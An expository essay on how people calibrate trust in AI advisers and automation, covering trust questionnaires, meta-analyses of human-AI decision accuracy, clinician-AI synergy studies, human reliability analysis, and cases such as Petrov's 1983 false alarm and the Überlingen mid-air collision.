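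Blattberg and Hoch's result does not justify equal weights everywhere, because their managers and models were both reasonably good and made different mistakes. In the emergency department, averaging 60 and 5 per cent gave 32.5 per cent and led to an overnight stay for the man with the suspected bleed, but the catalogue data give no reason to think that 32.5 per cent was closer to the truth than 14.

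### One scale or two

Most researchers who study trust as an attitude use questionnaires. One of the best known, which Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published in 2000, has 12 statements about an automated system. Seven are favourable (for example, that the system is reliable) and five are unfavourable (for example, that it is deceptive). People rate each from 1 to 7. Researchers often reverse the scores on the unfavourable statements and average all 12, which assumes that distrust is the opposite of trust.

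That assumption can erase differences between people. On a questionnaire with equal numbers of both kinds of statement, a doctor who knows nothing about a program might give every statement a 1, because she sees no grounds for calling it either reliable or deceptive. After reversal, her scores are 1 and 7, which average 4. Another doctor, who has strong reasons on both sides, might give every statement a 7. Her scores are then 7 and 1, which also average 4. Like the two doctors who both started at 0.5, they would probably react very differently to the next error.

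The evidence on whether trust and distrust need separate scales is mixed. Jian and colleagues found that people used words for trust and distrust as opposites, which supports a single scale. The management researchers Roy Lewicki, Daniel McAllister and Robert Bies argued in 1998 that the two can coexist, since relationships have many sides. When Randall Spain and colleagues analysed answers to Jian's questionnaire in 2008, the favourable and unfavourable statements formed two groups. But negatively worded statements often group together in questionnaires on any subject, partly because some people misread them. A stronger test would be whether trust and distrust scores together predict what people do better than the trust score alone. Until that is settled, reporting both scores is safer than averaging them, because readers can still combine them.

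Scoring mistakes can also distort the result. Ding and colleagues added answers about privacy concerns and risk aversion to the trust score without reversing them, so participants who worried more received higher trust scores.

### Saying, doing and being right

A sound questionnaire would still measure only what people are aware of and willing to disclose. In *Whether to trust*, Frame, Stothart and colleagues (2024) call this declared trust and distinguish it from demonstrated trust, which appears in what people do, and deserved trust, which depends on whether acting on the advice turned out well. They developed these measures in a three-month pilot in which ten adults received recommendations for better sleep. They argue for measuring both whether people choose a recommendation and whether they carry it out. Someone may, for example, accept the advice to avoid bright light in the evening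 and still use her phone at midnight.

Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, cite an experiment in which feedback on a system's performance raised people's stated trust without a matching change in their behaviour. They recommend that designers try to influence how people use a system, which can be observed, rather than how much trust people report.

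But behaviour alone does not show whether people rely on a system at the right times. Suppose two doctors each disagree with a program on 30 patients. In each doctor's cases, the program is right on 20 patients and the doctor on the other 10. Each doctor switches to the program's answer 21 times.

| | Switches when the program is right | Switches when the program is wrong | Correct final decisions |
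|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 15 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 19 of 30 |
| Second doctor | 20 of 20 | 1 of 10 | 29 of 30 |

Suppose two doctors rely on a program equally often. They might also report equal trust in it, even if the second is far better at telling when the program is right. Urging the first doctor to trust it more would probably lead her to accept more of its errors along with more of its good advice.

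Raees and Papangelis make this argument in their review of 22 experiments. A person can report great trust in a system simply because it agrees with her, so they conclude that trust scores do not show whether she relies on it appropriately. Ten of the studies used measures like those in the table, which count only cases where the person and the machine disagree at first. Another ten used an older measure that also counts cases where both were right from the start, although the advice may have made no difference. Someone given easy cases could therefore score well on the older measure without ever recognising an error.

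Of the 22 studies, 20 used novices and almost half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven simulated the AI. Most of the 22 measured one-off encounters, whereas a doctor may work with the same program for years and learn where it fails. Few of the studies could have detected partial trust that depends on such experience.

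## When partial trust makes joint decisions more accurate

The doctor who settled 29 of her 30 disagreements with the program correctly did better than she would have by always following it or always keeping her own answer. Real people seldom manage this. On average across experiments, people with AI help do better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

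### What hundreds of experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that they could compare tasks with different scoring. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the person and the AI did better alone, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

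The human-AI combination beat both partners by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the result depended heavily on how well that person chose between their own answer and the AI's.

Two of the tasks show the difference clearly, because the same researchers ran them with the same design and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in both. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on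 it.

A rough calculation fits this explanation. If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, someone who always picked the right side in a disagreement would score about 95 per cent on the bird photographs and 88 per cent on the reviews. People came close to that limit on the photographs but fell 19 percentage points short of it on the reviews.

The type of task also mattered. On decisions between fixed options, which made up about 85 per cent of the results, the human and machine together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, they did better by 0.19, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

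The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments, reads them and updates the averages. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers, all about generative AI and almost none of them in the earlier review. As in that review, combinations did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI by itself, and it falls to 0.20 when eight unusual experiments are left out. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

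The agents may have missed or misread studies, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. The system also accepts only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so most of the models it covers are probably older than the ones people use now.

### Why two calibrated probabilities are not enough

If people choose badly between two answers, a hospital could instead use a formula that turns the doctor's and the program's stated probabilities into a decision. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this cannot be guaranteed to work, even if the doctor and the program are both calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often things happen. For example, if a calibrated doctor gives a group of patients a 30 per cent chance of a serious bleed, 30 per cent of them have one.

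Suppose two hospitals each have 130 patients. The doctors and programs at both hospitals give the same probabilities to the same numbers of patients, but the bleeds occur in different groups of patients.

| Patients | Doctor says | Program says | Serious bleeds, first hospital | Serious bleeds, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 30% | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 30% | 60% | 10 | 0 |
| 40 | 60% | 60% | 20 | 30 |
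| 70 | 30% | 30% | 14 | 24 |

At the first hospital, the doctor gives 50 patients a 60 per cent chance of a serious bleed, and 30 of them have one. She gives another 80 patients a 30 per cent chance, and 24 of them have one. She is therefore calibrated, and so is the program. If each diagnoses a bleed whenever the probability is above 50 per cent, each is right about 30 patients in the first group and 56 in the second, or 86 out of 130 (66.2 per cent).

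Averaging the two probabilities makes the decisions less accurate. In the 20 disagreements the average is 45 per cent, which means predicting no bleed, and that is wrong every time. Averaging gives the right answer for 20 of the 40 patients to whom both partners gave 60 per cent and 56 of the 70 to whom both gave 30 per cent. In total it is right for 76 of the 130 patients, or 58.5 per cent. Siding with the more confident partner gives the same answers, because 30 per cent is further from 50 than 60 per cent is.

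The first hospital would do much better if it diagnosed a bleed whenever either partner did. It would then be right about 96 patients, or 73.8 per cent. At the second hospital, none of the patients the doctor and the program disagree about has a bleed. Both are again calibrated and each is right about 86 patients, but averaging gives 96 correct diagnoses, while diagnosing a bleed whenever either partner does gives 76. Nobody could tell from the probabilities alone which hospital they were in, but a record of how past disagreements turned out would show them.

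The theorem extends this to every fixed rule that uses only the partners' calibrated probabilities to give a yes or a no. If such a rule is never less accurate than the *weaker* partner, it must in effect always follow the same partner. Campagner and colleagues cite this result against rules based only on overall accuracy, but it applies even to rules that also use each partner's probability for each patient.

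Peng and colleagues start their proof with a rule that sometimes overrules the doctor and sometimes the program. They take a pair of probabilities at which the rule overrules the doctor, and invent patients for whom that pair comes up and the rule is wrong. They add other patients to keep both partners calibrated, chosen so that the rule does worse than the doctor and no better than the program. They then do the same for a pair at which the rule overrules the program. Across the two groups combined, the rule is less accurate than either partner.

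The one exception is when a calibrated partner gives a probability of exactly 0 or 100 per cent, because such predictions are always right and the rule can safely follow them. Being nearly certain is not enough. Suppose the doctor gives 100 patients a 95 per cent chance of a bleed and 95 of them have one. If the program disagrees with her about only five of the 100, those could be the five who don't have a bleed. Her 95 per cent would then be accurate across all 100 patients, but she would be wrong in every case where someone has to choose between her and the program.

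The theorem describes the worst case, so it does not imply that averaging usually does harm. It also applies only when answers are scored as right or wrong. When the score is the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth, averaging never does worse than the weaker partner. At the first hospital it does slightly better than both partners, with an average squared error of 0.218 against 0.222. The harm there came from converting a probability of 45 per cent into a "no".

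Peng and colleagues identify two conditions that make combining judgements work in other settings. One is independence, as in a jury whose members each tend to be right and make unrelated mistakes. A hospital cannot count on this, because a doctor and a program may find the same patients difficult. The other is information about how the partners' answers relate to each other and to the truth, which a hospital could collect by recording disagreements between the doctor and the program.

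### When the joint decision beats both partners

Campagner and colleagues found the exact condition for synergy, where the joint decision is more accurate than either the doctor or the program alone. Suppose that the joint decision always keeps an answer on which the two agree. It then differs from the program's answer only where they disagreed and the doctor's answer prevailed. Each of these cases adds one correct answer relative to the program if the doctor was right, and removes one if she was wrong. The joint decision is therefore more accurate than the program exactly when the doctor was right more often than wrong in these cases. Likewise, it is more accurate than the doctor exactly when the program was right more often than wrong in the disagreements where its answer prevailed.

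They applied this to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's output and then made a final decision. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts.

| What clinicians judged | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Right when they kept their own answer against the AI | Right when they switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% | 69% |
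| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Bleeding in colonoscopy videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% | 83% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% | 75% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% | 55% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% | 60% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% | 88% |

Only the last three studies achieved synergy. In the other four, clinicians who held out against the AI were wrong more often than right.

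In the knee study, clinicians and the AI disagreed 507 times. The clinicians kept their own answer 440 times and were right in 202 of those cases. They switched to the AI's answer 67 times and were right in 46. Overall, they were right in 248 cases, or 49 per cent, which is no better than tossing a coin. Always following the AI would have given the right answer in 56 per cent.

The clinicians who judged colorectal lesions disagreed with the AI 2,572 times. They kept their own answer 1,205 times and were right in 954 of those cases, and they switched 1,367 times and were right in 827. Overall, they were right in 1,781 cases, or 69 per cent. Their initial answers were right more often than the AI's in these disagreements, but if they had always kept them, they would have been right in only 58 per cent.

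Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting its mistakes. They have in mind what Meehl called broken-leg cases. In his example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it.

The AI was the stronger partner in all four studies, but clinicians relied on it too little, and the counts do not suggest that it made them passive. In the knee study, clinicians held firm in 202 of the 223 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, but accepted the AI's correction in only 46 of the 284 cases where it was right and they were wrong. In the other three studies, they kept about 85 per cent of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, but accepted only 34 to 41 per cent of its valid corrections.

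A more accurate AI makes synergy harder to achieve because the clinician is mistaken in a larger share of their disagreements. If she keeps her own judgment over the AI's as often as before, she will be wrong more often when she does.

People can achieve synergy even if they reject most good advice. In the colitis study, clinicians rejected the AI's valid corrections 345 times and accepted them only 174 times. They made up for this by rejecting its wrong answers 494 times and accepting them 141 times.

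People can abandon some of the answers they share with the AI and still end up more accurate than either was alone. In the X-ray study, clinicians abandoned a shared answer 26 times. The answer had been right in 16 of those cases and wrong in 10, a net loss of six correct decisions. When clinicians kept their own answer despite the AI's disagreement, they were right 45 times and wrong 9 times, which gave them 36 more correct decisions than the AI. When they switched to the AI's answer, they were right 38 times and wrong 5 times, which gave them 33 more correct decisions than their first answers. After subtracting the six, the final decisions still beat the AI by 30 and the clinicians' first answers by 27, out of 288. Campagner and colleagues prove that this subtraction gives the general condition for synergy, whether or not people keep every shared answer.

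Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI. The other two, on X-rays and colorectal lesions, used a real one and both found synergy, but two studies are too few to support a general conclusion.

Some features of the colorectal study may have made the clinicians look more skilful at choosing than they were. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) had 21 endoscopists diagnose 504 video clips, first without the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. Some of the changed answers may therefore reflect ordinary inconsistency. In 173 cases, the final answer was wrong even though the endoscopist's first answer and the AI's were both right, which the AI's advice can hardly explain. The AI could also fail to reach a diagnosis, and the counts probably include these failures as errors, because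 they cover almost every pairing of an endoscopist with a clip. Keeping a right answer was not a difficult choice when the AI had offered no diagnosis.

Even so, a separate analysis by Reverberi and colleagues found that the endoscopists told good advice from bad. Correct advice from the AI multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48, while wrong advice divided them by only 1.85. The endoscopists weighed their own opinion against the AI's advice according to how reliable each seemed for the particular lesion. The AI gave no reasons, but its label could change from one video frame to the next, which may have alerted them that the AI's confidence was low.

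### Which half to trust

A doctor who half-trusts a program might follow it in half of their disagreements. If she has no idea which half to choose, she will settle 50 per cent of them correctly on average, however good she or the program is. More generally, suppose that the program is right in a share *a* of the disagreements, and that she follows it in a share *q*, picked at random. Then:

share settled correctly = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − a)

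The result always lies between a and 1 − a, so this kind of partial trust can never be more accurate than always following whichever partner is right more often.

The formula can also measure how well the clinicians chose. In the knee study, the AI was right in 56 per cent of disagreements, and the clinicians followed it in 13 per cent. If they had picked that 13 per cent at random, they would have settled 46 per cent of disagreements correctly. They settled 49 per cent correctly, so their sense of when to switch added about 3 percentage points. In the colorectal study, random choice at the clinicians' own rate would have settled 49 per cent correctly, and they settled 69 per cent, a gain of about 20 points.

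Partial trust is useful, then, when a person can tell which of the AI's answers to trust. Persuading the knee specialists to follow the AI more often would have helped them, but only up to the 56 per cent that it achieved by itself. To do better, they needed to recognise the cases in which it was wrong. The weight of advice does not measure this ability, because it records how far people move towards the advice, not whether they do so in the right cases.

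In Campagner and colleagues' model, the situation guides the choice. It includes the details of the case and the passing state of mind of whoever makes the final decision, and they allow that it may have no complete or computational description. Their theorem holds without such a description because it depends only on who turned out to be right, but it gives no reason to think that a description is impossible. Some of what guides a doctor's choice may be easy to write down, such as her knowledge that the program has no field for painkillers. She may also sense that this patient is unlike the ones on whom the program does well, which she might find as hard to explain as any other intuition.

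### What confidence reveals

Researchers can already measure one part of this ability, metacognitive sensitivity, in programs as well as people. It is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which differs from calibration. A program that is right 66 per cent of the time and reports 66 per cent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. If it instead reported 90 per cent confidence in every right answer and 80 per cent in every wrong one, it would be badly calibrated, but anyone who knew this pattern could spot every error.

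A sensitive program, whose confidence reveals its errors, can be more useful than a more accurate one. Suppose a person and a program are each right 55 per cent of the time, the person's accuracy is the same on any kind of case, and the program's confidence reveals all of its errors. If she follows the program when it is right and relies on her own judgement for the rest, together they will be right in 55 + 0.55 × 45, or about 80 per cent of cases. With a program that is right 66 per cent of the time but gives no sign of its errors, she will be right in at most 66 per cent of cases, unless she has some other way of spotting them.

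Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with 110 people. Participants watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and said which of four colours was the most common. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. The researchers built five versions of the AI and assigned each participant to one. They measured each version's sensitivity as the probability that it was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

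| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66 per cent, people's final accuracy rose by 11 points as the AI's sensitivity increased. The AI that was right only 55 per cent of the time helped them as much as the best of the others, and significantly more than the three less sensitive ones. Participants saw the correct answer after each of their 100 trials, so they could learn how reliable the AI's confidence was. A doctor who rarely hears what happened to her patients could not learn this as quickly.

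Hospitals may not often face such a choice between accuracy and sensitivity, because the two tend to go together. When Li and Steyvers compared 102 versions of older language models on a reading test, the correlation between accuracy and sensitivity was 0.84. Sensitivity also matters less when the person is poor at the task. Someone who is almost always wrong should follow the program every time, so only its accuracy counts.

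The person's own sensitivity matters as well. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) asked 89 people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving and state their confidence. Participants then saw an artificial adviser's judgement and confidence before making a final judgement. Each worked with seven advisers, which differed in accuracy, confidence and how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. On average, the advice raised participants' accuracy by 9 or 10 percentage points.

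The researchers also used a model to calculate the best final judgements possible with the information participants had. In the first of two experiments, the model learned about the advisers from the result of each trial, as participants could. When the adviser was more accurate than the participants in that experiment, their final judgements were 6 points less accurate than the adviser's, whereas the model's would have been 6 points more accurate. A computer can therefore make at least part of the decision about whom to trust, and make it better than people. But in this task the model had to weigh only two judgements, two confidence ratings and a record of past results, with nothing comparable to a patient's appearance or a remark about painkillers.

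Zonca and colleagues trace the gap mainly to two errors. People gave their own judgements and confidence too much weight compared with the adviser's, and they did not consistently apply what they knew about an adviser's general accuracy and confidence to individual trials. They slightly underused even their own confidence, but the shortfall was more than seven times as large for the adviser's. In the second experiment, the researchers told 43 of the participants in advance how accurate they and each adviser were, and how well each one's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. These participants could then tell the advisers apart on all these points, but overall they used the advice hardly any better, so a lack of this information does not seem to have been the main cause.

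In the study by Zonca and colleagues, participants with higher metacognitive sensitivity came closer to the ideal use of advice, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy on the task. The most overconfident participants did worse and gave advice less weight. The researchers did not try to improve anyone's sensitivity, so the link may not be causal.

Individuals differed widely. The researchers divided people into thirds by how closely their use of advice matched the model's. The third who matched it most closely gained 13 points on average, and gained 7 even from an adviser who was less accurate than they were. The third who matched it least gained at most 2 points from most advisers and lost 4 with the inaccurate one. An organisation that looked only at the average gain would miss that some of its staff gained almost nothing from the same advice.

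People's sensitivity can be very low. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026) reports an average of 0.13 for people given guidance by an AI and 0.09 for people given guidance by other people, on a scale where 0 means that confidence carries no information about accuracy. More confident participants were still right more often. Scores on this scale also tend to be low when the task is hard, so these results do not necessarily mean that participants were poor judges of themselves.

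Campagner and colleagues point out that correcting a program's errors takes more than knowing how confident to be in one's own judgement. The emergency doctor may be only moderately confident that the man has a serious bleed, and the program may give its 5 per cent estimate with no indication of uncertainty. She can still be right to overrule it, because she knows that nobody entered the painkillers into it.

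## How safety engineering counts human judgement

A hospital can measure how well its doctors overrule a program by recording enough of their disagreements with it, but a nuclear power station cannot wait for a record of accidents. Its engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate beforehand how often operators will make mistakes, and combine these estimates with the failure rates of pumps and valves. The method gives each task a probability of human error without describing how the operator thinks.

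### Two people and a valve

One of the most widely used methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set it out for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Suppose a technician has to close a valve after a repair and a colleague then checks it. With invented numbers, an analyst would proceed like this:

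1. Split the job into tasks, here closing the valve and checking it.
2. Look up a nominal probability of error for each task. Say that technicians forget to close such a valve 3 times in 1,000.
3. Adjust for the conditions. If a heavy workload doubles the risk, the figure becomes 6 in 1,000.
4. Decide how far the check depends on the first task. A colleague who saw the technician reach for the valve may assume that it is closed.
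5. Multiply the technician's probability of error by the probability that the colleague then misses the error.

For the fourth step, let k be the probability that the colleague would miss an open valve if his check were completely independent. THERP raises this probability to:

P(second error, given the first) = a + (1 − a) × k

The weight a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. Analysts choose one of five levels according to how closely the two tasks are related in function, place and time. At high dependence, a is one half and the formula becomes (1 + k) ÷ 2.

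The following example is only an illustration, because Swain and Guttmann did not build THERP for AI. A machine inspects parts and misses 1 per cent of faults. A reviewer who would miss 5 per cent on her own then checks every part.

| Dependence | a | Reviewer misses a fault the machine missed | Both miss, per 100,000 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5% | 50 |
| Low | 1/20 | 9.75% | 98 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 18.6% | 186 |
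| High | 1/2 | 52.5% | 525 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1,000 |

At high dependence, about ten times as many faults get past both of them as when they are independent. Training the reviewer would hardly help. Cutting her own miss rate from 5 to 1 per cent would reduce the faults that both miss from 50 to 10 if she were independent, but only from 525 to 505 at high dependence.

The factory could easily overlook the problem, because her average performance would look normal. The machine misses 10 of 1,000 faults. If she misses 5 of those 10 and 45 of the other 990, she still misses 5 per cent overall.

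Trust is one source of this dependence. A reviewer who knows that the machine catches 99 per cent of faults may look less carefully at parts it has passed. Her trust is reasonable for most parts, but it makes her less likely to catch the few faults the machine has missed. Campagner and colleagues describe independence as an idealised setting in which neither side sees the other's output before judging. Even that setting would not guarantee independence, since a hairline crack may be hard for both the reviewer and the machine to detect.

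Some work on AI still multiplies the two error rates. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) projects that a person who catches 80 per cent of hazards and an AI that catches 60 per cent will together miss 8 per cent (0.2 × 0.4). The paper says that the benefit depends on their errors being only weakly correlated, but its projection assumes no correlation. If the AI checked the person's work at high dependence, it would miss 70 per cent of the hazards the person missed. Together they would miss 14 per cent, so adding the AI would cut the misses by 6 percentage points instead of 12.

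### How well the numbers predict real crews

The values of a in THERP had no documented basis. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park estimated a from the mistakes of students starting up a simulated reactor. In eight pairs of actions, it ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent. These figures are very rough, because each rests on only one or two students who failed at both actions. They may also be too high, because the eight include only pairs in which at least one student failed at both. Professional operators made too few errors on the simplified simulator for their data to be useful.

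The evidence is better on whether the methods as a whole can predict failures. In *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014), 13 teams of analysts estimated how often crews would fail at tasks in a full-scale reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. Fourteen licensed crews attempted the tasks.

In one emergency, a steam generator tube had ruptured, and the radiation indicators that would normally help to reveal it had failed. Seven of the 14 crews failed to identify and isolate the damaged generator. A team using THERP together with ASEP, a simplified version of it, had estimated the probability of failure at 0.02. If that estimate had been right and the crews' results were independent, the chance of seven or more failures would have been less than one in 200 million.

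Crews following written procedures had to keep working out what was happening as they went through the steps, and crews with the same procedures did this in different ways. The team had assumed that these crews would not need to diagnose anything, so the estimate left out the judgement that the procedures did not contain.

Other estimates were too pessimistic. When the simulated plant lost its normal supply of water to the steam generators, some crews started an emergency method of cooling the reactor too late. Most teams used THERP's dependence model to estimate the risk of a second failure, and their estimates were too high. All of those crews started the cooling before the core would have been damaged. New information can stop one error from leading to another, and analysts using a newer dependence model from the NRC examine how the first failure changes the situation for later actions.

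A second experiment used a simulator at an American plant. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, report that nine teams mostly ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty, but many underestimated the hardest one, which all four crews failed. Teams using the same method usually produced estimates within a factor of ten of each other. That agreement is useful for deciding which task to worry about most, but a factor of ten is as large as the whole difference between zero and high dependence in the factory.

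*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) could separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst because several teams applied each method. Much of the disagreement came from analysts' decisions about how to apply a method. Human reliability analysis therefore relies on expert judgement that nobody has fully written down, even though its output is a number.

Researchers have begun to consider how to include AI in such analyses. Skogstad and colleagues discuss the challenges of doing this for systems that advise operators or perform tasks themselves. One difficulty is that the methods rely on standard values, such as an error rate for a type of task. Engineers have decades of experience with people reading gauges, but much less with people checking the advice of a program that may soon change.

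### Petrov and the five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded at a Soviet control centre and the word "LAUNCH" lit up. Satellites had apparently detected an American missile, and within minutes the system reported five. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, had to decide whether the attack was real. He told his commander that the system was giving false information.

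"I was only 50/50," Petrov recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). He doubted the alarm partly because ground radar had not confirmed a launch. Radar could detect missiles only well after they took off, but he knew it was more reliable than the satellites. In other interviews, he said that a real attack would not start with only five missiles. The rest of his doubt was intuition, which he described to the broadcaster RFE/RL as "a funny feeling in my gut". A satellite had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for a launch, and the program meant to filter out such errors had failed.

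No procedure prescribed this judgement. Petrov based it on what he knew about two warning systems, what he expected of an enemy and a feeling he could not explain. An analyst who counted every departure from an automatic warning as a human error would have counted his decision as an error.

Petrov's decision was not reckless despite the even odds, because the two possible mistakes had different consequences. If he dismissed a real attack, Soviet leaders would lose some minutes before the radar detected it, but if he confirmed a false one, they might launch their own missiles. In the same Associated Press report, published by the Los Angeles Times, the retired Russian general Vladimir Dvorkin says that Soviet leaders would have waited for the radar in any case, so Petrov may not have prevented a war.

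One good outcome is also very weak evidence that officers should overrule such alarms. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have made the same decision, and so would about half of officers who tossed a coin. Even an officer who is right about only one alarm in twenty will sometimes be right when it matters, and people will remember the one who was. To know whether officers who overrule alarms are right more often than wrong, we would need a record of how they responded to many alarms, including real ones.

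### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths over southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a system that detects other aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The two units coordinate their first instructions, so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

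BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews about nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | As the Tupolev begins to descend, TCAS tells its crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain starts to obey TCAS |
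| 33 | A pilot in the Tupolev points out that TCAS says "climb", and the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster, but the aircraft keeps descending |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The investigators concluded that TCAS would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed its first instructions accurately. The controller's instruction, though late, would also have averted the collision if TCAS had given no instructions, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. Instead, the Boeing crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

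The Tupolev's crew had some grounds for trusting the controller more than TCAS. Their operations manual treated a controller's instructions as the most important protection against a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. International rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and one of them left pilots free to use their best judgement. But the crew had poor information on which to base that judgement, because the controller told them the other aircraft was ahead to the right when it was to the left.

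Petrov and the Tupolev's crew both acted against a machine's warning. Petrov could discount the satellites without making any other system less reliable, but TCAS's instruction to the Boeing was safe only if the Tupolev's crew obeyed the one it received. When a machine coordinates several people, letting each of them decide how far to trust it can remove the protection for all of them. The investigators therefore recommended in October 2002 that pilots be required to follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous.

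The accident also shows how dependence between protections can defeat several of them at once. Technical work on the control centre's systems that night had disabled the visual collision warning on the controller's screen, which would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the impact. The same work had cut off the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes ahead and tried eleven times to call Zurich. A second controller was resting, as was usual at night, and nobody had told the man on duty that the visual warning was off. An engineer who multiplied the failure rates of these protections as if they were independent would have greatly underestimated the risk.

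### Ironies of automation

In the year of Petrov's decision, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators usually have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

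Automation makes both of these tasks harder. People cannot watch a display attentively for much more than half an hour if hardly anything happens on it. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and operators need them when something has already gone wrong. The operators of Bainbridge's time had learned by running plants by hand. She warned that the next generation would lack that experience, and they could not acquire expert intuition by watching, because it needs practice and feedback. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to act.

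In the factory example, losing practice would raise k, the reviewer's own chance of missing a fault. It could also raise a, because a reviewer who becomes less confident that she can spot faults has more reason to defer to the machine.

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues looked for this kind of loss by testing 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who said their minds wandered less while the automation was flying tended to do better. The researchers did not test the pilots before they had used automation, so the study does not measure how much skill they lost.

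A 2025 study in Poland did measure doctors' performance before AI was introduced. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. They counted how often experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma when working without the AI. The endoscopists did so in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

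This result is worrying because each missed adenoma may later become a cancer. But the study was observational, and other things, such as the patients or the workload, may also have changed. The detection rate in examinations *with* the AI was only about 25 per cent, also lower than before its introduction, which suggests that loss of skill may not be the whole explanation. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The endoscopists may have kept the skill but searched less attentively when the AI was off. A trial that randomly assigned some endoscopists to keep working without AI could separate the effect of using it from other changes.

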